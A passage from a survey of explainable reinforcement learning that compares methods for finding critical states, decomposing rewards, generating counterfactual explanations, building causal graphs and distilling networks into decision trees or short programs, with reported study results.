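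An important state may also leave little room for improvement. The RICE paper acknowledges that an agent may already take the best action in a critical state, in which case more practice from that state achieves little.

### Small errors by a robot arm

A robot arm that copies human demonstrations seldom takes a random action, but it is often slightly off. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, therefore measure the worst that a small error can do. Their method, SCRIM, gives a state the score

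C(s) = max F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a), over all errors δ within a set limit

Here, a is the demonstrated action, and F is a learned estimate that rises as failure becomes more likely. To find the worst errors, the researchers use reinforcement learning to train an adversary to make the task fail by adding small disturbances to the arm's actions. In three of the four simulated tasks, the disturbance could be at most 0.005 in each direction, where actions range from −1 to 1.

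When the arm had to pick up a hammer, SCRIM's score peaked as the gripper lined up over the handle, before it touched anything. A slightly misaligned gripper can drop the hammer. The best-to-average gap missed this phase and peaked when the arm was in contact with objects. Ciftci and colleagues explain that an average over all actions includes many the arm would never take, and requires accurate Q-values for all of them. SCRIM needs accurate estimates only for actions close to the ones the arm takes.

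They then trained new policies on the same demonstrations, giving more weight to critical states. The average success rate over the four simulated tasks was 61.5% with SCRIM's weights, 48.5% with equal weights, 46.0% with weights from the best-to-average gap, and 49.2% with weights from the variance of the Q-values. SCRIM didn't help with inserting a peg (25% against 26%), where the original policy was already accurate in the critical states. On a real arm, successes in 25 attempts rose from 14 to 19 for stacking cubes and from 14 to 22 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. These gains suggest that SCRIM finds states worth practising, though they don't confirm its score for any particular state.

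### Decisive steps in language-model agents

A language model that answers questions by searching the web also makes a series of decisions, such as which words to search for and which page to open. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 294 states from 70 such tasks. At each state, the model chose its action several times, finishing the task without further randomness after each choice. The paper defines the state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final rewards.

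In more than half of the states, the agent's choice had almost no effect. In about 10%, the standard deviation of the reward was above 0.4. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this means the less common result occurs more than one time in five. Choosing a search or a page mattered more than reading the results or writing the answer, and the first few steps generally mattered more than later ones.

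This measurement is too slow to repeat throughout training, so CARL uses entropy as a substitute. It treats high entropy as the sign of a critical state, the reverse of Huang and colleagues' rule, because critical states had higher entropy in the sample. In the earlier example with three actions, the standard deviation is 0.44 for the first state and 0.21 for the second, so the first state is more critical by both CARL's definition and its substitute.

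The two rules suit different questions. Huang and colleagues reward their agents for acting randomly, so an agent's certainty about an action suggests that a random choice would lead to a worse result. Shen and colleagues look for decisions where the model is uncertain and its choice changes the result. If the model nearly always makes the same bad search, having it choose again rarely changes anything, so the mistake gets a low score.

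CARL explores alternatives mainly at high-entropy states, and updates the model only on actions from states where it has tried more than one action. The usual method, GRPO, gives every step in an attempt the same credit. With a 4-billion-parameter model and up to 32 steps per question, CARL averaged 59.2 on seven sets of questions, against 57.4 for GRPO, and used 72% fewer actions for updates. In a version with up to ten steps, choosing at random where to explore alternatives lowered the score from 58.4 to 56.2, which indicates that entropy helps find useful states.

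A varying result doesn't prove that the action at a given step made the difference. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, describe a group of attempts in which a model correctly declined to act because a tool was missing. Its response was a clean refusal every time, yet the reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. They separate the two sources of variation with a standard identity:

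Var(z | x) = Var over a of Q(x, a) + average over a of Var(z | x, a)

Here x is the context, a is the model's action and z is the reward. The first term is the variance due to the action, and the second is noise from later events. Suppose the model chooses equally often between two actions. If one always succeeds and the other always fails, the total variance is 0.25, all of it due to the action. If both succeed half the time, the total is still 0.25, but it is all noise. To tell these cases apart, the researchers sample several actions in the same context, then replay what follows each one several times.

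They tested this on tasks where the model at first lacked a tool, or a piece of information that a tool needed. They trained the model's response either before or after the missing item arrived:

| Missing item | Response trained | Variance due to the action | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Before it arrives | 0.0103 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Tool | After it arrives | 0.0267 | 0.140 | 0.283 |
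| Information | Before it arrives | 0.0361 | 0.435 | 0.473 |
| Information | After it arrives | 0.0000 | 0.435 | 0.445 |

In both tasks, training the response with the higher variance worked better. The test was small, though, with only one run for each of the less promising responses. The best response to train also seems to depend on the model. With a different model, Chen and colleagues trained the response that came before the missing tool arrived, and accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points.

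### Shared importance and unnoticed mistakes

Most of these scores rate each step separately, which can be misleading when the outcome depends on several steps together. Suppose a car has ten steps in which to change lanes before its exit. Failing to change lanes at any one of the first nine barely reduces the return, because the agent will change lanes at the next step. Each of those steps therefore has a gap near zero, and the tenth step's gap reflects the full loss from missing the exit, even if the agent normally changes lanes at the third.

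A mask network randomises many steps in the same episode, so it can account for some combinations of steps. But Cheng, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss steps whose effects cancel out. If a random action would add 10 to the return at one step and subtract 10 at another, randomising both leaves the total unchanged, and the mask network may rate both a serious mistake and a skilful recovery as unimportant. SCRIM has a related problem because its estimate of failure assumes that the adversary will keep disturbing the arm. If the adversary is almost certain to ruin the task later, an error now barely changes the estimate, so the present state gets a low score.

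Choosing moments by an agent's own Q-values can also miss its worst mistakes. Suppose a self-driving car has not learned that red lights matter, and at a red light it gives driving on, slowing down and stopping a Q-value of 5 each. The gap is zero, so HIGHLIGHTS would leave the scene out of its video. Huang and colleagues hope that a person would notice that the critical states include no red lights and take control when one appears. They admit that this is demanding, since the person has to guess from a few examples which other states the policy treats as critical.

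Measuring the actual return avoids this dependence on the agent's estimates, provided the simulator penalises running a red light. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, so that one agent's estimates can reveal what another has missed. This would work only if at least one agent had learned to stop at red lights.

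## Why this action and not another?

An importance score can show that a decision mattered without showing what the agent stood to gain from it. When the floor in E is slippery, the robot in D goes up because that action has a slightly higher Q-value than going right. We can't tell from the Q-values whether it prefers the upper route because it is safer or because it is shorter. People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind, and a *contrastive* explanation compares the agent's action with that alternative. Some describe the agent's own estimates, while others describe the world it acts in, and the two kinds can conflict.

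### Splitting the reward into named parts

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into parts with meaningful names, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each part c. The parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summing over all parts c

The robot's reward has two natural parts, one for the goal and one for the pit:

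| Action in D | Goal | Pit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Right | 0.729 | −0.090 | 0.639 |
| Difference | −0.073 | +0.090 | +0.017 |

Going up is worse for reaching the goal, but its advantage in avoiding the pit is larger. "It went up to keep clear of the pit" is therefore true of this robot. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a *reward difference explanation*.

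With many parts, the full list of differences is hard to take in. A *minimal sufficient explanation* keeps only the reasons that settle the matter. Suppose a delivery robot takes a shortcut over rough ground instead of the road:

| Route | Fuel | Speed | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −2 | 8 | −5 | 1 |
| Road | −6 | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| Difference | +4 | +2 | −3 | +3 |

The first half of the explanation is the smallest set of advantages that add up to more than all the disadvantages. The disadvantages total 3, and the gain of 4 on fuel is enough to outweigh them, so the explanation leaves out speed. The second half lists the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary. We find them by dropping the smallest advantage from the first half and looking for the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds what is left. Fuel is the only advantage in the first half, so dropping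 it leaves zero, and damage is enough to exceed that. The resulting explanation is that the robot took the shortcut because the fuel it saves outweighs the extra damage.

If the shortcut instead lost 4.5 on damage and 0.5 on comfort, the disadvantages would total 5, and the explanation would need both fuel and speed, because the advantages without speed would total only 4. The loss on damage alone exceeds 4, so the explanation would leave out comfort.

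The explanation depends on how the designer divides the reward. If fuel were split into two parts, one for each of two motors, with a gain of 2 on each, no single advantage would outweigh the original loss of 3. The explanation would then have to include two of three equal advantages, and a fixed ordering would determine which two.

To decompose a reward, the designer has to find parts that add up to it, make the environment report each one separately, and train the agent on them. This is easy for a game like Dota 2, where one well-known agent's reward had more than ten components, but a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing has no obvious parts. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, an earlier version of the idea, Erwig, Fern and colleagues had programmers label the reward types in their code. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement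 Learning Agents* extends decomposition to actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a value estimate together.

The learning rule also matters. An earlier algorithm, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), moves each Q_c towards

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′), over all actions a′

where r_c is the reward just received for part c and s′ is the next state. This is the right target only if the agent will do whatever is best for part c from then on. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a different target:

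r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ is the action with the highest total in s′

Each part then estimates what the agent will collect by following its actual policy. These estimates provably converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table.

In a small gridworld with a treasure worth 15 and gold bars worth 10, the HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. HRA calculated the treasure part of the value of hitting the wall as if the agent would take the treasure on the next move, a delay that lowers the treasure's value by only 0.15 when γ = 0.99. It calculated the gold part as if the agent would go for the gold instead. Hitting the wall therefore seemed to lead to both rewards, so the agent kept doing it and got neither.

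The HRA agent's reward bars poorly predict the rewards it will collect, but they correctly explain why it walks into the wall, because it chooses actions by adding up the values they show. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that reward bars are faithful because the decomposition is part of the agent's decision model. This is true for the agent's choices, but their own agents use HRA's update, so the bars may not match the rewards those agents later receive.

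The same distinction applies when the simulator is wrong. If our robot trained on a firm floor but the real floor is slippery, its pit bar for turning right will be zero. The bar correctly shows the robot's estimate, but the estimate is wrong for the real floor.

Juozapaitis and colleagues used reward bars to find a problem in Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a spacecraft. Designers had added *shaping rewards*, small rewards for behaviour such as slowing down and approaching the pad, to make learning easier. Even near the ground, these determined almost every choice, and the penalty for crashing had little effect. Juozapaitis and colleagues also found that HRA had learned large positive values for parts of the reward that can only be negative. They traced this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights.

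The bars don't show when the agent expects each reward. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) proposes splitting the estimate by time step instead of by type.

### The smallest change that would alter the action

Another kind of contrast fixes the alternative action and looks for a change to the state that would have led the agent to take it. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) defines a *counterfactual state* as one that differs minimally from the actual state but in which the agent chooses the alternative action. In the paper's Seaquest example, the agent would turn its submarine around and fire if an enemy appeared on the left.

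Atrey and colleagues altered the game state and let the game redraw the frame, but Olson and colleagues use a neural network to draw it:

1. The agent's network turns the original frame into a list of numbers, from which its last layer calculates the action probabilities.
2. A search looks for the nearest list for which the agent would choose the alternative action. The search uses a compressed version of these lists, which helps it avoid ones that match no realistic frame.
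3. A second network, the generator, draws a new frame from the new action probabilities and a separate encoding of the original frame.

The generator could copy the original frame without using the action probabilities. To prevent this, Olson and colleagues train the encoding to contain as little information about the agent's action as possible. The generator then needs the probabilities to reconstruct the parts of the frame that the action depends on.

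The search applies the agent's last layer in step 2, before the generator draws the picture, so these steps don't guarantee that the agent would choose the alternative action if it were given the finished picture. The pictures can also show the game incorrectly. One Seaquest picture contained two submarines, although the game has only one. Small objects such as shots sometimes disappeared, and in Pong the missing object could be the ball.

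Olson and colleagues tested the pictures on 60 people who were not machine learning experts. Participants had to say which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. One agent could not see its own ship, but the two scored almost equally well. Half the participants saw generated pictures, and the other half saw real frames in which the agent had taken a different action. These frames were chosen from 25 million as the closest to the original in the agent's own encoding.

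| Explanation | Found the faulty agent, before | Found the faulty agent, after | Named the fault, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Closest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody identified the fault correctly before seeing the explanations. The real frames were realistic but often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, such as extra rows of enemies. The fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant.

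The good result for generated frames comes partly from the design of the test. The faulty agent's ship stayed in the same place in every frame generated for that agent, which gave participants a consistent clue. The researchers had also adjusted the generator's training for this agent to make the changes more visible. Participants also saw the changed pixels highlighted, and they said they relied mainly on the highlights more often than mainly on the new frame.

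### Counterfactuals for agents with goals and a past

In the grid, a counterfactual state can show at most that the robot in D would have turned right if it had been in E, which doesn't explain why it took the long way round. A more useful counterfactual is that turning right would have been better if the penalty for falling into the pit had been less than 0.81.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, by Jasmina Gajcin and Ivana Dusparic, argues for widening the definition of counterfactual explanations used for classifiers, in which changing the input features leads to a different label. For an agent, the change could also be in its goal, its preference among objectives, an outside event or a social expectation. The result could be a different plan or policy rather than a different action. For example, a passenger in a self-driving taxi may wonder why it is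 taking a detour. The useful answer is that the taxi is going to collect someone else and would otherwise have gone straight to the passenger's destination.

In AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning interview with Jasmina Gajcin* (2022), Gajcin gives the example of a car that fails to slow down and causes an accident. The explanation might be that the car would have braked if it had preferred safety to speed. This is harder to check than an explanation based on a change to the input, because a trained network with one fixed reward has no setting for how much it prefers safety. Someone would have to train a second agent with different rewards, and that agent might also differ from the first in other ways.

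Gajcin and Dusparic also object that two states can have similar features even when getting from one to the other is difficult or impossible. In chess, moving a pawn back one square changes the board very little, but the rules don't allow it. An explanation that depends on such a change is of little use to someone who wants to know how the game could have gone differently.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that brings four counterfactual methods to more realistic systems. GANterfactual-RL learns from a dataset to turn a state in which the agent takes one action into a similar state in which it takes another. The three versions of RACCER instead search through the simulator, giving priority to counterfactual states that are few actions away, that the agent's policy is likely to reach,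 and that don't depend on luck. RACCER-Rewind changes the agent's past actions, and RACCER-Advance explores its possible future.

The researchers tried the library on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, where an agent moves bikes to prevent shortages. They explained 100 decisions, each from a state with 38 features:

| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Features changed |
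|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 0.001 s | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 s | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 100% | 59% |

GANterfactual-RL is fast only after more than half a day of training. A state counted as plausible if it met three conditions, one of which was that no station held more bikes than it had room for. RACCER meets these conditions automatically because it visits only states that the simulator can produce. If the simulator leaves out something important, such as a road closure that delays deliveries, RACCER can find states that are possible only in the simulator. Changing 31% of the features means about 12 changes, which is a lot for a person to compare, and the study did not include users.

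### Showing what would have happened

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a method that shows what would have happened if the agent had chosen a different action. At each step of an episode, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its policy, for seven steps in all. It then returns the simulator to the original state and continues with the agent's preferred action. Viewers see both outcomes in one video. In a driving task, the counterfactual car appears as a red rectangle that moves away from the real car.

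To choose which moments to show, the program compares the two futures by their final states:

importance = |V(final state, chosen action) − V(final state, second-best action)|

Amitai and colleagues first tried choosing moments by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. In those states, the agent had such a strong incentive to return to its original path that forcing a different action led to an almost identical future. Because forcing a single different action often changes little, they suggest forcing a series of them in future work. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous action reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a related method that learns a whole counterfactual policy, with tests in diabetes control and Lunar Lander.

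Amitai and colleagues compared COViz with reward bars in two user studies. They trained three agents to drive on a simulated highway, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four scenes per agent and judged which of two rewards mattered more to the agent. Each of the 115 participants in the first study saw one kind of explanation, while each of the 49 in the second saw all three.

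| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either method alone in both studies. It was always tested last in the second study, so practice may have helped there, but practice can't explain the first study's result. The paper describes both single methods as better than random, but its sample question has two options, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. If all the questions had two options, only the combination beat guessing.

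Participants' opinions did not match their results. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last. In the first study, people who saw only the selected scenes gave the fewest correct answers but reported the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

The two methods may work well together because reward bars show what the agent expects, while COViz shows what happens in the simulator. For the agent that kept walking into the wall, the bars would show the expected gold, and the video would show that it never collected any. A video alone could also mislead. If the simulator's floor is firm and the real one is slippery, the robot will cross E safely in every video. Even with an accurate simulator, one pair of videos may differ by chance, and a robot that slips one time in ten will usually cross safely in a single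 video.

### Causal graphs

A video shows that one action led to a better result than another, but viewers have to work out why. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues build explanations from a graph of causes and effects. Their graph for the strategy game StarCraft II connects quantities such as the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and destroyed enemy units. Each arrow is labelled with an action. For example, the arrow from workers to supply depots is labelled with building a depot.

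The researchers draw by hand the arrows that link actions to the quantities they affect and, eventually, to the reward. While the agent trains, a regression model learns from its experience how much each action changes each quantity. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from it to the reward and reports the first and last links of the chain. To explain why the agent did not take another action, the program compares that action's chain with the chain for the action taken and reports where they differ. For example, when someone asks why the agent did not build barracks, the program compares the agent's one supply depot with the three it would need for barracks to be the better choice. The resulting explanation is that more depots will help the agent eventually destroy more enemy units and buildings.

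In a study with 120 participants, people who received these explanations were better at predicting the agent's actions and more satisfied than those who received the baseline explanations. The effect on trust was not statistically significant.

Madumal and colleagues say that the model approximates the causal structure of the environment. It contains nothing from the agent's policy network, so two agents that build a depot for different reasons could get the same explanation. For example, the Pong agents located the ball by watching the opponent's paddle. A sensible person building a causal model of Pong would draw an arrow from the ball's position to the result of moving the agent's paddle, and the explanation would be that the agent moved to meet the ball. This is correct about Pong but leaves out how the agent chose the move. Any real cause that the person left out of the model would also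 be missing from its explanations.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, learn the arrows from data instead. Experts still choose the quantities. In MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game, these are counts of each type of unit on the blue side, which the agent controls, and on the red side. The program replays many episodes and considers every ordered pair of quantities. For each pair, it fits a set of regression trees that predict how the second quantity will change from the value of the first and of all the others. The estimated effect is

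effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

where f is the prediction, 0 and 1 are two standardised values of the first quantity (its average and one standard deviation above), and x holds the other quantities fixed. The model gives a range of estimates, and the program draws an arrow if the central 95% are all positive or all negative. One graph summarises all the episodes, and another shows the effects in a single state.

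To test whether the graphs match the agent's behaviour, Zhang and colleagues used them to predict its actions:

| Environment | Quantities | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

Learning a graph took at most half a second, compared with up to 23 seconds for an older method. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about the graphs than they seem. The test left out states that CausalXRL could not explain because the graph gave no cause for the action. The predictions also come from large sets of regression trees, which often predict better than one decision tree or a linear model. A fairer comparison would use the same sets of trees without the graph.

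Eight experienced strategy-game players also predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS. They got all eight answers right with CausalXRL's graphs, but only four of eight with SHAP values and access to earlier states. Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. One question was which type of blue unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. Since the graph shows estimated effects between unit types, players could almost read the answer from it.

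The paper describes the graphs as surrogates of the agent's behaviour rather than accounts of its internal reasoning. The graphs also combine the effects of the game's rules with those of the agent's choices. For example, more blue barracks lead to more light units partly because the rules require barracks to build them, and partly because this agent chooses to build them. The data come from games against one opponent, so the graphs may also reflect that opponent's habits.

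Errors in the graph are hard to spot. The calculation assumes that the experts have included every relevant quantity. If they miss one that affects two others, the program may draw a false arrow between those two. Zhang and colleagues therefore include the elapsed time, because many quantities increase together as a game goes on. The program can also miss real causes. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 90% to 95%, the arrow from red barracks to red heavy units disappeared, even though barracks produce heavy units under the game's rules. At 99%, the arrows between blue heavy and blue ranged units, which they had interpreted as a trade-off in the agent's strategy, disappeared too.

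## Can the policy be replaced by one a person can read?

A *surrogate policy* is a simple, readable policy, such as a decision tree, trained to imitate the network. Unlike a causal graph, which can only describe how an agent behaves, a surrogate can play the game. Some people use it to explain a network that still chooses the actions, and others use it to replace the network. A replacement only has to act well, whereas an explanation has to match what the network does and what its choices depend on.

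A decision tree is a series of questions about the state. Each compares one feature with a threshold, and every path ends in an action. For the robot on the firm floor, two questions are enough. If the robot is in the right-hand column, it goes down. Otherwise, it goes up from the bottom row and right from any other row. This tree reproduces the whole policy, and anyone can check it in a few seconds. But neither the goal nor the pit appears in it, so it shows what the robot does in D without showing why that is a good idea.

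### Why plain imitation fails

Surrogates often work badly when they are made in the obvious way, by recording the network's states and actions over many episodes and training a tree to predict the actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The tree learns only from states that the network reaches. After one mistake, it may be in a state the network would never have reached, where it has no training examples, so it makes more mistakes. If it errs with probability ε in the network's states, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in an episode of T steps.

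Suppose the tree errs once in a thousand steps and an episode has 100 steps. If it always recovers immediately, it averages 0.1 mistakes per episode. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it averages about 4.9. Its accuracy on the recorded data is 99.9% in both cases.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and records what the expert would have done in the states the learner reaches. It adds these examples to the earlier ones, retrains the learner on all of them, and repeats. This works well if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, where recovery is impossible, DAgger is no better than plain imitation.

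### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapt DAgger to decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses a trained network and its Q-values:

1. The network plays several episodes, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. The program draws a training set from these records, favouring states where a mistake is costly, and fits a tree to it.
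3. The tree plays the next episodes. The program records the states it reaches and the action the network would have taken in each.
4. The program adds the new records to the old ones, draws a new training set and fits a new tree.
5. After many rounds (80 for Atari Pong), the program keeps the tree that does best in validation.

The weight of a state in steps 2 and 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

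If the network always takes its best action, this is the best-to-worst gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to measure state importance. On the firm floor, the gap is about twelve times as large in E as in D, so if the robot visits both equally often, E appears about twelve times as often in the training set. A small tree can't copy every decision, so the weights favor copying the ones where a bad choice loses the most reward.

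Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with a hypothetical row of states. The best policy goes left and takes an exit with a reward of T. A policy that always goes left chooses the same action everywhere except at the exit, so it misses the exit and gets no reward. A policy that always goes right chooses a different action almost everywhere, but it reaches another exit with a reward of nearly T.

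In Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, VIPER needed far smaller trees than DAgger to reach the same score:

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

For cart-pole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, a decision tree with three nodes (one question and two actions) got a perfect score. For the simulated robot HalfCheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, against the network's 4,189.

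The tree that plays Pong perfectly contains 384 questions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees are not really readable, because people can look up the rules behind any one action but can't work through the tree. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not make the best trade-off between size and performance. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, which instead trains a tree directly on the reward, so the tree people read is exactly the policy that the algorithm trained. SYMPOL's trees have about 50 nodes on average.

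VIPER's Pong tree also receives different inputs from the network it imitates. The network gets the screen, while the tree gets numbers describing the ball and the agent's own paddle. If the network had learned to locate the ball from the opponent's paddle, as the agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied had, the tree could play just as well without revealing that the network relied on that paddle.

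### What software can prove about a tree

Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because software can prove things about them. They tested this on a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, for which VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in trials. Because the tree divides the possible states into regions with one action each, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, whether the tree can lose can be written as a set of linear inequalities, which a solver can check. The researchers tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which would mean the tree can play forever.

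The solver found a case in which the tree loses. The ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it. The original network did not lose in this case, so the imitation had introduced the fault. After the researchers added one question at the top of the tree, the solver proved that the tree never loses. The proof doesn't apply to the network, which may have faults of its own.

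Their other guarantees are narrower. The proof that the pole stays up covers ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers had no equations for Atari Pong, so they calculated only how far the inputs could shift before the tree's action changed. This took less than three seconds per state. For a neural network, an existing tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

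Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, use decision trees to check, rather than replace, the networks that control simulated teams of five to seven drones. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time and met 16 of 18 requirements. The estimated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. Because the trees and networks sometimes disagree, the result for the trees does not prove anything about the networks. The researchers therefore simulated the networks as well, and the safety figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points, which is good evidence but not proof. Software can check the trees, but each has about 1,800 questions, too many for a person to read.

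### Policies written as short programs

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as a program. A person first specifies the form of the program, which for a car-racing simulator was a set of standard feedback controllers with conditions for switching between them. An algorithm then searches for a program of that form that imitates a trained network. Like DAgger, it keeps adding examples of the network's actions in states that the program reaches. Without these added examples, it found no program that could finish a lap.

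One resulting program controls acceleration with two of the 29 available sensors:

acceleration = 3.97 × gap + 0.01 × sum of recent gaps + 48.79 × latest fall in engine speed

The gap is the difference between a target engine speed and the current one. The target is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. An engineer can see at once that the car slows down when it drifts from the centre.

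The program was slower than the network, taking 61.6 seconds per lap against 54.3 on one track and 2:39 against 1:50 on a harder one. But it finished on all four tracks it had not trained on, while the network crashed on every one.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better on new tracks because they drove more slowly. They trained networks with half the usual reward for forward speed. Only 17 of the 45 networks learned to complete their training track, so the cautious reward did not make training reliable. Of those that did, between 69% and 100% also completed each new track. On the harder training track and its two test tracks, these networks were also faster than the program. These results undermine the idea that the program did better on new tracks because it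 was a program.

### Policies that act through named concepts

A concept-based policy has two parts. The first turns the state into answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is moving left, and the second chooses an action from those answers alone. If the agent makes a bad move, a person can check whether one of the answers was wrong and correct it. Someone who didn't want a Pong agent to rely on the opponent's paddle could leave it off the list. (Researchers also look for concepts inside ordinary trained networks, but there the network doesn't have to act through them.)

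People usually choose the concepts by hand. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice. Two states with the same answers look identical to the policy, so their method tries to give different answers to states with different Q-values. It measures the difference between two states by

D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|, over all actions a

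On the firm floor, the robot goes right in both D and E, so it does not need a concept that separates them. But going down is fatal only in E, which makes the difference 1.66. The method would therefore rate the concept "the pit is below" as useful, even though it changes neither action. If ε is the largest difference between any two states that share the same answers, the loss in value is at most 2ε / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, this is 200ε, so the guarantee is weak unless such states have almost identical Q-values.

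The researchers let the method choose a quarter of the available concepts and compared it with three simpler ways of choosing. When all the answers were correct, it beat the best alternative by 159% in cart-pole, 44% in a diabetes simulator, 28% in a gridworld and 5% in Atari Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. When they corrected half of the concepts in less well-trained agents, its policies again scored highest, by margins from 0.5% to 87%.

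A small neural network still chooses the action in these policies. In Pong, a quarter of the concepts amounts to 57 yes-or-no answers. People can read the policy's inputs, but not the rule that turns them into a move.

### A linear rule for each region

Trees and yes-or-no concepts suit agents that choose from a short list of actions. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) handles continuous actions, such as how hard to push, by dividing the state space into Voronoi regions. Each region contains the states closer to its centre than to any other centre. Within a region, the action is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant.

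The algorithm starts with one region and fits its formula to the network's recorded actions. It then uses the critic, the network that estimates Q-values, to find states far from the centre where the formula's action has a low Q-value. It places new centres among these states, fits the formulas again and repeats. The table compares this with placing new centres at random:

| Task | Network's return | Return, critic-guided | Formulas | Return, random | Formulas |
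|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The critic mainly saves formulas. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, one version needed only three. The formula for the valley floor is

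force = −1.846 × position + 39.945 × velocity − 1.567

At position −0.573, this pushes a stationary car left, up the opposite slope. If the car is moving right at more than about 0.013, it pushes right. A person can follow this strategy, but the surrogate for BipedalWalker is harder to follow because it has 117 formulas with 24 inputs each. It also loses more than a quarter of the network's return. Deproost and colleagues concede that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any insight.

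The way the algorithm chooses new centres may be flawed, because a low Q-value can mean either that the formula copies the network badly or that the situation is hopeless whatever the agent does. VIPER avoids this confusion by using a difference between values. The Voronoi method also learns only from states that the network visited, so its errors can build up, as Ross and colleagues describe.

### A good replacement can be a poor explanation

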